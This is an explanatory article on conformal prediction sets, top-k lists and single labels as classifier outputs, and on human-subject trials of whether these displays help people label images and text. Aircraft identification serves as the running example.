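# Prediction sets and ranked candidate lists in place of single classifier labels

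## How single labels, ranked lists and prediction sets are made

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or radar returns, into a fixed list of classes. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute a score for every class. The usual display shows only the name of the class with the highest score. This single label, which researchers also call "top-1", looks the same whether that class led by a wide margin or a narrow one.

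Two other displays keep more of what the network computed. A top-k list shows the k highest-scoring classes, with k the same for every case. A prediction set shows a group of classes whose size varies from case to case, and its designer chooses in advance how often it should contain the true class, say in 90% of cases. "Candidate list" is a looser term for any ranked list of possible identities that a person sees, with or without such a guarantee. Researchers have tested whether people decide better with the longer displays, but far more often on online volunteers, fingerprint examiners and doctors than on people who identify aircraft. The displays are built the same way in every setting.

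In an invented example, a classifier with four classes scores an aircraft filmed through haze at 0.46 for airliner, 0.33 for military transport, 0.16 for maritime patrol aircraft and 0.05 for bomber. The single label is "airliner". The top-3 list is airliner, military transport and maritime patrol aircraft, in that order. A prediction set with a 90% target might well contain the same three classes, but only by coincidence. Another aircraft, filmed in clear air, scores 0.92 for airliner, 0.05 for military transport, 0.03 for maritime patrol aircraft and almost nothing for bomber. The top-3 list still has three classes, two of them there only to fill it. The prediction set shrinks to a singleton, meaning a set with exactly one class, which here is "airliner".

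### Where the scores come from

The numbers in the example are softmax scores. The last layer of the network produces one unbounded number z for each class, and the softmax function turns these into positive numbers that add up to 1:

f(x)_i = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

Here x is the input, K is the number of classes and f(x)_i is the score of class i. For the hazy aircraft, raw outputs of 2.22, 1.89, 1.16 and 0 have exponentials of roughly 9.2, 6.6, 3.2 and 1. These add up to 20, and dividing each by 20 gives 0.46, 0.33, 0.16 and 0.05.

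Rescaling the scores to add up to 1 makes them look like probabilities, but it does not make them match how often the network is right, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out. The 0.46 would be a real probability only if 46% of all the inputs that receive 0.46 for airliner were airliners. The scores also cover only the listed classes. A drone is not on the list here, but it would still get four scores that add up to 1, and one of them might be high.

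The best-known problem with softmax scores is overconfidence. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared a five-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer one on a standard image dataset. The older network's average score for its chosen class roughly matched its accuracy. The deeper network was more accurate, but its average score was well above its accuracy. They suggest, without claiming to have proved it, that the cause is the training objective, which rewards a high score for the true class. A network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still improve on that objective by pushing the winning scores closer to 1. In one training run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse.

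Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every z by a single number T, which the engineer fits on held-out cases. With T = 2, the hazy aircraft's scores become 0.36, 0.31, 0.21 and 0.12, in the same order as before but closer together.

The 2017 finding that neural networks are overconfident is no longer a safe general rule. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that several newer image models are underconfident on familiar kinds of image, meaning that their scores are lower than their accuracy. Temperature scaling cut the average gap between score and accuracy from 0.094 to 0.016 for one of these models, ConvNeXt. Distribution shift, a change between the cases used for calibration and the cases met in use, raised confidence relative to accuracy across the models they tested, though by much less in the newer ones. Under the two most severe levels of simulated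 image damage, temperature scaling increased the gap for one of the newer models.

Models that classify satellite and aerial pictures show the same weakness. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image models on such pictures with simulated cloud added. At the heaviest cloud level, mean accuracy fell to 0.15 and the models remained overconfident, so a rule that withholds low-confidence answers would have withheld almost none. Neither temperature scaling nor averaging several models fixed this. The pictures show land cover and ground scenes rather than aircraft in flight, so the 0.15 figure can't be assumed to hold for an air-defence sensor, though such a sensor also has to work in changing weather.

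*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a theorem about networks built from ReLU units, a very common component that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If almost any input is scaled up far enough, away from the training data, the softmax score of some class approaches 1. Temperature scaling does not prevent this. The theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because it assumes unbounded inputs and pixel values are bounded. Still, it is a good reason not to treat a score near 1 as a sign that the network has seen something similar before.

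### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction works with any scores, good or bad, and uses labelled cases to work out how low a class's score must be to safely leave the class out. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed it in the 1990s. The most widely used version is split conformal prediction. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes it roughly as follows.

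1. Set aside n labelled cases that the network never saw in training. These form the calibration set.
2. For each of them, compute the conformal score s(x, y) = 1 − f(x)_y, where y is the true class. The score is high when the network did badly: a true class with a softmax score of 0.98 gives 0.02, and one with 0.07 gives 0.93.
3. Choose the error rate α, the limit on how often the set may miss the true class. Sort the n conformal scores and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q̂. The brackets mean "round up".
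4. For a new input, compute 1 − f(x)_y for every class y, and include each class for which the result is at most q̂. In other words, include every class with a softmax score of at least 1 − q̂.

Suppose an engineer has 19 labelled aircraft and wants α = 0.1. Since (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, the threshold is the 18th smallest conformal score. If the scores, in order, are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.13, 0.17, 0.21, 0.26, 0.31, 0.38, 0.44, 0.52, 0.60, 0.68, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.93, the threshold is 0.85. The prediction set then includes every class with a softmax score of at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15.

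For the aircraft in clear air, 0.92 passes while 0.05 and 0.03 do not, so the set is {airliner}. For the aircraft in haze, 0.46, 0.33 and 0.16 pass and 0.05 does not, so the set is {airliner, military transport, patrol aircraft}. The patrol aircraft passes by only 0.01, so a slightly different batch of 19 calibration cases could have left it out.

*Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows a similar pattern in real prediction sets for pictures of emergencies, also at α = 0.1. The set for an unmistakable fire contains only "Fire", while the set for a traffic accident in fiery light contains both "Fire" and "TrafficCollision".

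Why should a threshold from 19 old cases hold for a new one? Imagine that someone already knows the new aircraft's true class and computes its conformal score along with the others. There are now 20 scores. If the new case is just another draw from the same pile, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. The set contains the true class exactly when the new score is no higher than the 18th smallest of the old ones, and that happens exactly when it ranks among the 18 lowest of the 20. The chance is 18/20, or 90%. For general n the same reasoning gives

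P(true class in set) = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α,

leaving aside ties between scores. Coverage, the share of cases in which the displayed set or list contains the true class, also cannot exceed 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the guarantee does not come from padding the sets without limit.

This argument does not depend on the network's accuracy. A bad network gets the same coverage as a good one, but its sets are larger. Angelopoulos and Bates note that if the scores were pure noise, the sets would be random selections of classes, large enough to contain the true one at the promised rate.

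The argument does need exchangeability, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) define in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* as the property that any reordering of the cases leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one source satisfy it, and so do random draws without replacement from a fixed collection. Nineteen video frames of a single airliner followed by a frame of another aircraft violate it. So do 19 clear-weather cases followed by one in fog, because fog pushes the new score toward the high ranks. If the true class's conformal score exceeded 0.85 in 30% of foggy cases, coverage in fog would be 70%, but the screen would still show "90%". An opponent who learns which profiles the classifier mistakes for airliners can break exchangeability on purpose, a problem most civilian users do not have. Hullman and colleagues list methods that reweight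 the calibration cases or move the threshold as errors are discovered. These methods require knowing how conditions have changed or learning the true answers promptly, and an air-defence crew may be unable to do either.

The number of labelled cases also matters, because the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets and a user has only one. Long-run coverage varies between calibration sets, following a beta distribution. With n = 19 and α = 0.1, the mean is 90%, but about one calibration set in twelve would yield coverage below 80%. With 1,000 cases, coverage typically falls between 88% and 92%, and Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about that many. If α is smaller than 1/(n + 1), step 3 requires a score beyond the end of the list, and the only valid answer is to show every class. A 95% guarantee therefore needs at least 19 cases, and a 99% guarantee needs at least 99, which may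 be more labelled sightings than anyone has of a rare type of military aircraft.

### When a set comes out empty

If the engineer uses a better network, whose 18th smallest conformal score is 0.40, a class needs a softmax score of at least 0.60 to enter the prediction set. The set for the aircraft in clear air is still {airliner}, but the set for the aircraft in haze is empty because its highest softmax score is 0.46.

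An empty set is odd but not a malfunction, because it counts as a miss and the procedure may miss in 10% of cases. With a cutoff above 0.5, every set is either a singleton or empty, since two scores above 0.5 would add up to more than 1. An empty set means only that no class reached 0.60. The danger is that an operator could read it as "none of these types" or, worse, "no threat". Designers can remove the problem by always including the top class, which can only raise coverage.

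### Adding up scores, and penalising long sets

The simple score 1 − f(x)_y is computed for each class separately. It gives small sets on average, but according to Angelopoulos and Bates these tend to include the true class too rarely for hard groups of cases and too often for easy ones. An alternative method, adaptive prediction sets (APS), adds up the classifier's scores from the top of the ranking down. For the aircraft in haze, the running totals are 0.46, 0.79, 0.95 and 1.00. APS adds classes to the set until the total passes a threshold, which again comes from the calibration set.

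With a thousand classes, APS runs into trouble at the bottom of the ranking. Hundreds of classes have tiny scores there, and their order is mostly chance. When some calibration cases have their true class down in that tail, the threshold rises to reach them and every set fills up with junk. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, add a penalty for rank and name the result regularized adaptive prediction sets, or RAPS. A class y enters the set if

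ρ(y) + u · f(x)_y + λ · max(0, rank(y) − k_reg) ≤ τ.

Here ρ(y) is the total score of all classes ranked above y, and u is a random number between 0 and 1 that smooths the jump from one class to the next. The last term is the penalty, which is zero for the first k_reg classes and grows by λ with each further place down the ranking. The threshold τ is the smallest value at which the sets cover the required share of the calibration cases.

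With k_reg = 2, λ = 0.1 and, for simplicity, u = 1, the running totals for the aircraft in haze become 0.46, 0.79, 1.05 and 1.20. If calibration gives τ = 0.96, the set is {airliner, military transport}. Without the penalty, the patrol aircraft's total would be 0.95 and the set would include it. The engineer also has to compute τ from penalised totals, so that the rank argument still applies and the coverage guarantee holds.

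Angelopoulos and colleagues compared methods at 90% coverage on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 everyday classes. With a standard network (ResNet-152), APS sets held 10.4 classes on average and RAPS sets 2.11. A fixed-length list, with its length tuned to reach the same coverage, needed 2.63. The advantage of RAPS over the fixed list is modest, about half a class per picture. It would probably matter less for a classifier with four aircraft types, which has few unlikely classes to leave out. On a second, harder batch of photographs, the RAPS sets grew to 5.69 classes and the fixed lists to 7.18. Coverage stayed at 90% because the researchers recalibrated on pictures from the new batch.

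### What "95%" refers to

The guarantee so far applies only to marginal coverage, the average over all cases, so the errors can be concentrated in one group. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine two groups that make up 90% and 10% of cases, with sets that always contain the true label for the large group and never for the small one. Coverage is still 90%, as promised. If the large group is airliners and the small one is bombers, the display leaves out the correct label for every bomber.

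Conditional coverage rules this out by requiring the rate to hold separately within each named class or group. Engineers can achieve it by calibrating each group separately, if they have enough labelled cases of each. They cannot get useful coverage for every individual input. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) gives a new proof of this known result. If a method guarantees 90% coverage for each single input, whatever process generates the data, then for any input that has no chance of recurring exactly, its sets must contain on average at least 90% of all the classes. With four aircraft types, that is an average of at least 3.6 types per set. A method that ignored the picture could do as well by listing all four types nine times out of ten and none the tenth time.

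On ImageNet, the coverage of RAPS sets varied with their size. With a heavy rank penalty (λ = 1) and a 90% guarantee, sets with at most one class contained the true class 93% of the time, while sets of four to six classes, which RAPS gives to harder images, did so only 83% of the time. A lighter penalty made coverage considerably more even but produced longer sets.

A figure such as "95%" therefore describes the procedure over many calibration sets and many cases, not any single prediction set. Hullman and colleagues compare the mistake of applying it to a single set to a familiar misreading of 95% confidence intervals, one that even researchers make. The mistake also appears in the literature on the method. In *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, Bellotti and Zhao (2025) give the example of a patient whose 95% set is {B, D} and write that "the disease is either B or D with 95% probability".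 That reading is wrong because the same procedure, at the same 95%, can produce an empty set, which has no chance of containing the true class. A set with every class in it is certain to contain the true class, provided that the true class is on the list at all. For sets in between, the probability can be above or below 95%, and the guarantee is not enough to determine which.

### What reaches the viewer

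| Display | Order of candidates | Scores | Length | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single label | Only the winner | Optional | Always one | None |
| Top-k list | Shown if ranked | Optional | Same for every case | None by default; the hit rate is known only after testing |
| Prediction set | Optional | Optional | Varies with the scores | Chosen in advance; holds on average for exchangeable cases |

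The "optional" entries are important design choices. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) showed people sets and top-3 lists with a coverage rate but without the model's ordering or scores, to isolate the effect of varying length. A viewer who sees {airliner, military transport, patrol aircraft} in no particular order cannot tell that the scores were 0.46, 0.33 and 0.16. As Hullman and colleagues put it, a set carries no measure of how credible its members are. A ranked top-3 list for the aircraft in clear air gives the order but doesn't show that the first name scored 0.92 and the third 0.03. A designer can print a prediction set in ranked order with the scores beside it, and the only loss is simplicity, though the scores may be misleading for all the reasons above.

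In the guarantee column, the entry for ranked lists also depends on how k is chosen. Cresswell and colleagues note that whoever fixes k has to accept the resulting error rate and can only estimate it afterwards from labelled cases. Another option is to pick the smallest k that reaches 90% coverage on a calibration set, as Angelopoulos and colleagues did for their comparison. The list then has a guarantee, but its length still gives no information about the individual case.

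None of the displays reflects how serious each mistake would be. The set for the aircraft in haze left out the bomber because the bomber's score was 0.05, and it would have done so even if overlooking a bomber were a hundred times worse than overlooking an airliner. Whoever acts on the set has to weigh that separately.

Reliance is the extent to which a person's decisions follow the machine's output, and overreliance is following that output when it is wrong. Bellotti and Zhao name overreliance among the risks of AI, along with the opposite error of irrationally underrating the machine. A set or list is wrong when the true class is missing from it, so a person who picks patrol aircraft from a set that also contains the correct answer, airliner, has made an error, but not one of overreliance.

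The adoption rate is how often people choose an answer from the displayed set or list. It is easy to measure but can mislead, because whether a high rate is good depends on coverage. Suppose the sets for 100 aircraft contain the true class in 90 cases, and an operator picks from the set in 95. At least five of those picks came from sets that lacked the true class. An operator with an adoption rate of 90% might have picked from all 90 sets that contained the true class and none of the others, or from all 10 that lacked it and only 80 that contained it. To distinguish these cases, an experimenter has to report adoption separately for the sets that lacked the true class.

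## A controlled trial of fixed lists and variable sets

Longer displays are worth having only if they help people decide better. In one of the first tests of this, *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022) asked 30 people online to label the same 18 photographs from CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small pictures in 100 classes. Half saw the classifier's single label beside each picture, and the other half saw a prediction set with a 90% target, made with RAPS, the method that penalises long sets.

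The people with sets trusted the classifier more than the single-label group did (8.00 out of 10 on average, against 5.87) and rated its output as more useful (6.94 against 5.43). But both groups labelled 76% of the pictures correctly, and higher trust is not a benefit in itself if accuracy stays the same. On the easiest third of the pictures, the people with sets were more confident, yet their accuracy was 87%, against 90% for the single-label group, a gap small enough to be chance.

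Equal scores in such small groups don't show that the displays are equally good. The margins of error are consistent with a true difference of about seven percentage points in either direction. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, also judge that 15 people per group were too few to detect a difference in accuracy.

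A second problem is that the choice of pictures favoured the sets. Babbar and colleagues picked six of the 18 because the single label was wrong while the set contained the true class. In the other 12, both were right. This roughly matched the classifier's usual accuracy of 65%, but it also meant that every set contained the true class, whereas sets with a 90% target should miss it in about two pictures out of 18. Accuracy did not rise even with this advantage.

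Their second experiment, with 60 people and 15 pictures, did include sets that missed the true class. Half of the people saw ordinary RAPS sets, and half saw the output of a modified method that makes no suggestion when a person is likely to do better than the classifier and otherwise gives smaller sets. Accuracy was 76% with the modified method and 67% with ordinary sets, but that comparison combines the effects of smaller sets and withheld suggestions. On the 12 pictures where both methods gave a set containing the true class, accuracy was 88% with the modified method and 81% with ordinary sets, which is borderline evidence (p = 0.058) that smaller sets help.

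On the remaining three pictures, the ordinary sets lacked the true class, and people picked a wrong class from the set 93% of the time. One picture showed a forest, and its set was {willow tree, snake, ray, crocodile, lizard}. People who got no suggestion for these pictures did better, though still worse than on the others. By the definition given earlier, the 93% is a very high measure of overreliance. But it comes from only three pictures, all chosen because the classifier failed on them, and "willow tree" is not an absurd answer for a forest. The figure should not be applied to other tasks, but it is a reason to look for the same measurement in larger experiments.

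### How the trial worked

Cresswell and colleagues criticised the hand-picked pictures and designed their own trial to avoid them. They drew the test cases at random, assigned people to displays at random, and preregistered the trial, which means that they published their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. The trial had three tasks:

- **Images.** People saw a photograph of an everyday object for 0.22 seconds and chose among 20 classes, such as bucket, candle and bottle opener. The photographs come from ObjectNet, a dataset of objects in deliberately awkward views.
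- **Emotions.** People read a comment from the website Reddit and chose one of ten labels, such as gratitude, annoyance or neutral. The dataset is GoEmotions.
- **Named entities.** People read a sentence from Wikipedia with one name highlighted and chose which of 20 kinds of thing it named, such as a politician, a sports team or a military conflict. The dataset is Few-NERD.

For each task, one group worked without help, one saw a top-3 list and one saw a prediction set made with RAPS. Each of the nine groups had 50 people. After 20 practice cases, each person answered 100 test cases in the image task or 50 in either text task. All the classes stayed on the screen, and people could choose one from outside the list or set. They earned a flat fee and a bonus for correct answers.

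To give lists and sets the same coverage, Cresswell and colleagues measured how often the top-3 lists missed the true class on calibration cases and used that miss rate as the error rate α for the prediction sets. People saw the resulting coverage figure but not the order of the candidates or their scores. In the emotion task, the screen read "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of", followed by the candidates. This wording applies the coverage rate to a single set, which is the misreading described in the previous section.

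On the test cases, the classifiers performed as follows.

| Task | Single label correct | Coverage of top-3 lists | Coverage of prediction sets | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Named entities | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

In every task, the lists contained the true class slightly more often than the sets did, by 2.6 percentage points for emotions, so coverage was not matched exactly. If this difference had any effect, it put the sets at a disadvantage.

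The trial's conditions were easier than those an air-defence crew faces. The test cases came from the same source as the calibration cases, so the stated coverage was about right, and nobody was trying to deceive the classifier. The volunteers also learned the correct answer after every case, so they could judge how far to trust the display. An operator may learn an aircraft's true identity much later or never. But the volunteers had no special training in their tasks, as an operator would.

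### Accuracy rose, speed mostly did not

The next table gives a p-value and an effect size, d, for each comparison. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the display had no effect. The effect size is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. Cresswell and colleagues counted p-values below 0.05 as significant and treated d values of 0.4 to 0.7 as medium effects.

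| Comparison | Images | Emotions | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, top-3 list above no help | p = 0.1, d = 0.3 | p = 0.00005, d = 0.8 | p = 0.003, d = 0.6 |
| Accuracy, set above no help | p = 0.00005, d = 0.8 | p < 0.00001, d = 1.0 | p < 0.00001, d = 1.0 |
| Accuracy, set above top-3 list | p = 0.01, d = 0.5 | p = 0.02, d = 0.4 | p = 0.0008, d = 0.7 |
| Time, top-3 list against no help | p = 0.6, d = 0.1 | p = 0.1, d = 0.3 | p = 0.3, d = 0.2 |
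| Time, set against no help | p = 0.07, d = 0.4 | p = 0.3, d = 0.2 | p = 0.00006, d = 0.9 |
| Time, set against top-3 list | p = 0.2, d = 0.2 | p = 0.5, d = 0.1 | p = 0.00004, d = 0.9 |

People with prediction sets were more accurate than people with top-3 lists in all three tasks. In the emotion task, average accuracy was 59.1% with prediction sets and 55.4% with lists. A difference that small could easily have gone unnoticed in the earlier study, which had 15 people per group.

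The accuracy tests were one-sided, so they checked only for an improvement. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values for sets against lists, to 0.02, 0.04 and 0.0016. All three would still be below 0.05, though only just for the emotion task. Cresswell and colleagues also departed from their registered plan. They replaced a dataset of Twitter posts with Few-NERD after finding that many posts were not in English, and they compared pairs of groups with Welch's t-test instead of the planned analysis of variance. Neither change looks like an attempt to get a better result. People were also more accurate with sets than with lists in all three tasks, which were unrelated and used separate samples, so the evidence for the overall finding is stronger than the weakest single result.

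However, no group saw a single label, which is what most classifiers display now. The trial supports prediction sets over top-3 lists and over no help, but it doesn't show whether they beat single labels. Babbar and colleagues made that comparison and found no difference in accuracy, but their study had too few people to settle the question.

Response times did not improve as consistently. Sets made people clearly faster only in the named-entity task. In the emotion task, people without help were fastest on average, though the difference could be due to chance. Top-3 lists did not reliably change speed in any task. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that reading and weighing a set takes time, which can cancel out the time a shortlist saves. Short sets alone don't guarantee faster responses, since the image task had the shortest sets and no significant gain in speed.

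In the image task, the picture vanished after 0.22 seconds, but people could then take as long as they liked to answer, as in the other tasks. The task therefore didn't test decisions under time pressure. The response times show how fast people worked when a flat fee gave them some reason to finish early, but not how accurate they would have been with only five seconds to decide.

### Singletons, longer sets and a weaker classifier

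Much of the benefit came from singletons. Cresswell and colleagues sorted the cases by the size of the classifier's set and compared all three groups on the same cases. This was necessary because the classifier tends to produce singletons on easy cases, where even people without help did better. The set group's advantage was still largest on singletons, in both accuracy and speed. For these cases, a top-3 list adds two other names, and the trial's lists did not show which name the classifier ranked first.

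Cresswell and colleagues then recruited 150 more people for two follow-ups. The follow-ups and the breakdown by set size were not part of the registered plan, and they present both as insight without claiming significance.

One follow-up used the same emotion classifier and coverage target but tuned RAPS less well, so the average set grew from 2.49 to 2.77 classes. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. People did about equally well on sets of a given size under both settings, but the second setting produced fewer singletons. This fits the idea that most of the benefit comes from singletons, though the evidence is thin. Each average has a standard error of about 1.2 or 1.3 points, so the 2.2-point difference has a standard error of about 1.8 and could well be chance. The larger sets still beat the top-3 lists by 1.5 points, but that could well be chance too.

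The other follow-up used a weaker image classifier, whose top label was right 61.1% of the time instead of 83.3%. Its top-3 lists missed the true class in about 20% of calibration cases instead of 6.5%, and the coverage target for the prediction sets dropped to match. Switching from the weaker classifier to the stronger one improved people's accuracy much more with sets than with lists, although coverage rose by a similar amount for both. The stronger classifier produced many more single-label sets, but its top-3 lists always had three labels, so people using the lists did not get the full benefit of the better classifier.

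### Shorter, or more informative?

Prediction sets were shorter on average than top-3 lists, which left fewer wrong labels to choose from. Their length also varied with the difficulty of the case, so a person could tell from it when to accept the suggestion and when to think harder. Cresswell and colleagues attribute the gain in accuracy to both differences and do not claim to separate their effects.

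The later analyses don't separate the two explanations either. A singleton is both the shortest useful set and the strongest sign of confidence, so both explanations predict that it will help most. The badly tuned sets in the emotion task were longer and less often singletons.

An extra group could have helped separate the effect of the information in a set's length from the effect of a shorter list. This group would have seen the usual top-3 list, marked "sure" if the conformal method would have given a singleton and "unsure" otherwise. The mark would have conveyed some of that information without shortening the list. If this group had done as well as the people with sets, the information would be the likelier cause. The cause hardly matters to a designer choosing between a top-3 list and a prediction set, because a set brings both advantages. It matters a great deal if the alternative is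 a single label with a warning for doubtful cases, which is even quicker to read.

The role of coverage is uncertain too. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same group, cites the trial as evidence that set size influences human accuracy more than coverage does. The main comparison can't show this, since it held coverage nearly constant by design. The results with the weaker classifier give the claim some support, because coverage changed about equally for both displays but accuracy did not.

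The coverage rates, roughly 92% to 98%, were those that a list of three names achieved, and no one chose them because they suited people. A different rate would have produced sets of different lengths and perhaps a different result. Hullman and colleagues caution against using any single experiment to decide which coverage level or algorithm works best for people.

### How often people chose from the set

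The adoption rates were close to the coverage figures on the screen.

| Task | Coverage stated on screen | Adoption, top-3 list | Adoption, prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 94% | 97% | 95% |
| Emotions | 92% | 94% | 92% |
| Named entities | 98% | 99% | 99% |

Cresswell and colleagues point out that people relied on the lists, but not the sets, more than the stated coverage justified. They suggest that a varying length may better convey when to trust the display. The difference is small, and most of it disappears if one compares adoption with the coverage the lists actually achieved on the test cases. In the emotion task, the lists contained the true class 94.4% of the time, so an adoption rate of 94% was not too high. A gap of about two points remains only in the image task.

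These totals also don't show whether people rejected the right sets, because they combine sets that contained the true class with sets that lacked it. They therefore provide no figure comparable to the 93% that Babbar and colleagues reported for their three pictures.

Another source of error was picking the wrong label from a set that contained the right one. In the emotion task, people with sets chose from the set 92% of the time and were right 59.1% of the time, so at least 33 answers in every 100 were wrong picks from the set. Only about 8 sets in 100 lacked the true class, so in at least roughly a quarter of all cases, people picked a wrong emotion from a set that included the right one. One comment in the trial agreed with another user and hoped that all was well with them. Its set was {admiration, approval, optimism}, and the correct answer was optimism, but a careful reader could plausibly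 choose approval.

These mistakes are not overreliance, and higher coverage would not have prevented them. Showing the classifier's ranking might have prevented some, since its top-ranked label was correct 67.2% of the time. A display for actual use need not hide the ranking, so the trial may understate how well people can do with a prediction set.

### When the classifier does better alone

In the image task, all three groups beat the classifier's accuracy of 83.3%, including the people who had no help and had seen each picture for less than a quarter of a second. In the two text tasks, the classifier's single label was more accurate than the people, even when they had prediction sets. For emotions, the gap was about eight percentage points. If only average accuracy mattered, it would have been best to use the classifier's single label in those tasks without human input.

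Some of that lead may come from training, since each text classifier had trained on examples from the dataset it was tested on. Which emotion a comment expresses is partly a matter of opinion, and a classifier can learn the habits of the people who wrote the official answers. The volunteers had 20 practice cases to learn those habits. The image classifier, which people beat, had no training on ObjectNet. A military classifier that encounters aircraft and conditions missing from its training data may be closer to the image task in this respect, but that is a guess.

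Average accuracy also hid large differences between classes. The image classifier's accuracy varied across the 20 objects with a standard deviation of 13.4 percentage points, compared with 7.8 for people without help. People with sets improved on backpacks, books, candles and sandals, where the classifier was strong, and sometimes did better than either people or the classifier alone. But they tended to do worse than people without help on bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and cellphones, where the classifier was weak.

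A guarantee of marginal coverage allows losses on some types of object. Cresswell and colleagues balanced the classes, so each type counted equally and losses on a few of them showed up in the average. In an air picture full of airliners, a rare type of military aircraft would hardly affect the average, so a display could make operators worse at recognising that type while their overall accuracy went up.

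## Labelling clear and degraded images with four displays

Zhang and colleagues ran a larger experiment that tested single labels and the effect of a distribution shift, which Cresswell and colleagues did not. One group saw single labels, and many of the images were damaged badly enough to void the coverage guarantee. The researchers recruited 600 people online to label 16 photographs each, choosing from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and analysed the answers of 599.

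The recruits were split into four equal groups. One worked without help, one saw the classifier's single label with its softmax score, and one saw a top-10 list with scores. The last group saw a prediction set, made with RAPS at a 95% target, which listed classes in the classifier's order but without scores. All recruits could choose a class outside the display by typing a name, searching by keyword or browsing a tree of categories, and could view a sample picture of any class. They earned $4 plus 25 cents for each correct answer. The 16 images took them about 20 minutes on average, or more than a minute each, and an air-defence crew may have less time than that.

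### Damage, difficulty and set size

The classifier, a 101-layer neural network, correctly labelled 82.5% of undamaged images. Zhang and colleagues used 25,000 undamaged images as the calibration set and made damaged copies of another 25,000. They tried 15 kinds of damage and chose five that greatly reduced the classifier's accuracy: snow, frost and three kinds of blur (defocus, zoom and glass), added by software at maximum strength. Glass blur reduced accuracy to 29%. The damage is a form of distribution shift, so the damaged images are called "shifted" and the others "clear".

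An image counted as easy if the softmax score of its true class was at least about 0.49, and as hard otherwise. (Zhang and colleagues state this cutoff as a cross-entropy loss of 0.72, which is minus the natural logarithm of the score.) The single label was therefore almost certain to be right on easy images. No operator could sort images this way, because doing so requires knowing the true class.

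Zhang and colleagues then divided the easy and the hard images of each kind into those with smaller and those with larger prediction sets, splitting each group at roughly the median set size. "Smaller" was relative to the group, so a set of 60 classes counted as smaller for a hard image under glass blur. They discarded images with wrong official labels or no clear subject, then picked ten for each of the eight combinations. Each person saw one image from each clear group and three from each shifted group.

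| Images | Average set size | Single label correct | True class in top-10 list | True class in set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, easy, smaller sets | 2.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear, easy, larger sets | 19.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear, hard, smaller sets | 8.0 | 40% | 100% | 90% |
| Clear, hard, larger sets | 51.5 | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Shifted, easy, smaller sets | 5.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
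| Shifted, easy, larger sets | 28.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shifted, hard, smaller sets | 30.1 | 0% | 60% | 90% |
| Shifted, hard, larger sets | 90.8 | 10% | 20% | 90% |

Zhang and colleagues give set sizes of 2.6 and 19.5 when discussing the hard clear images, but those figures are for the easy ones.

This balanced mix has far more long sets than ordinary use would. Of the 25,000 undamaged images not used for calibration, 56% received a set with at most one class, while the clear images in the experiment had sets of about 20 classes on average. Sets with a single class helped people most in the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, so a test with few of them probably understates how useful sets are on clear images.

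### Accuracy with each display

Average accuracy was 0.41 without help, 0.63 with the single label, 0.64 with the top-10 list and 0.66 with the prediction set. People were much more accurate with any of the three displays than without help, and accuracy differed little between the displays.

Some of that help may be specific to a task with 1,000 class names. Unaided people labelled only 53% of the clear images correctly, and they had to find the official name as well as recognise the object. Hullman and colleagues point out that working through about 1,000 labels takes so much effort that a person may reasonably check only a few, and that a set removes part of this effort. A set would not save this effort for an operator who knows a dozen aircraft types by heart.

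The averages also hide opposite effects. The next table gives accuracy with 95% intervals, the ranges that most probably contain the true average according to the statistical model. A dash marks a result that Zhang and colleagues plotted but did not report as a number.

| Images | No help | Single label | Top-10 list | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, hard, smaller sets | – | 55.6% (47.2–63.7) | 64.5% (56.4–71.7) | 74.2% (66.5–81.3) |
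| Shifted, easy, both set sizes | – | 89.6% (85.5–93.4) | 85.7% (81.0–89.6) | 79.5% (75.1–83.6) |
| Shifted, hard, smaller sets | 23.6% (19.3–27.6) | 16.9% (13.5–20.7) | 36.3% (31.4–41.3) | 45.1% (41.0–51.6) |
| Shifted, hard, larger sets | 52.2% (47.0–57.7) | 40.9% (36.1–46.0) | 30.1% (25.3–34.4) | 51.1% (45.9–56.5) |

On easy shifted images, people shown prediction sets did about ten percentage points worse than people shown the single label. The single label was always right on these images, so every other class in a set was a wrong answer they could choose.

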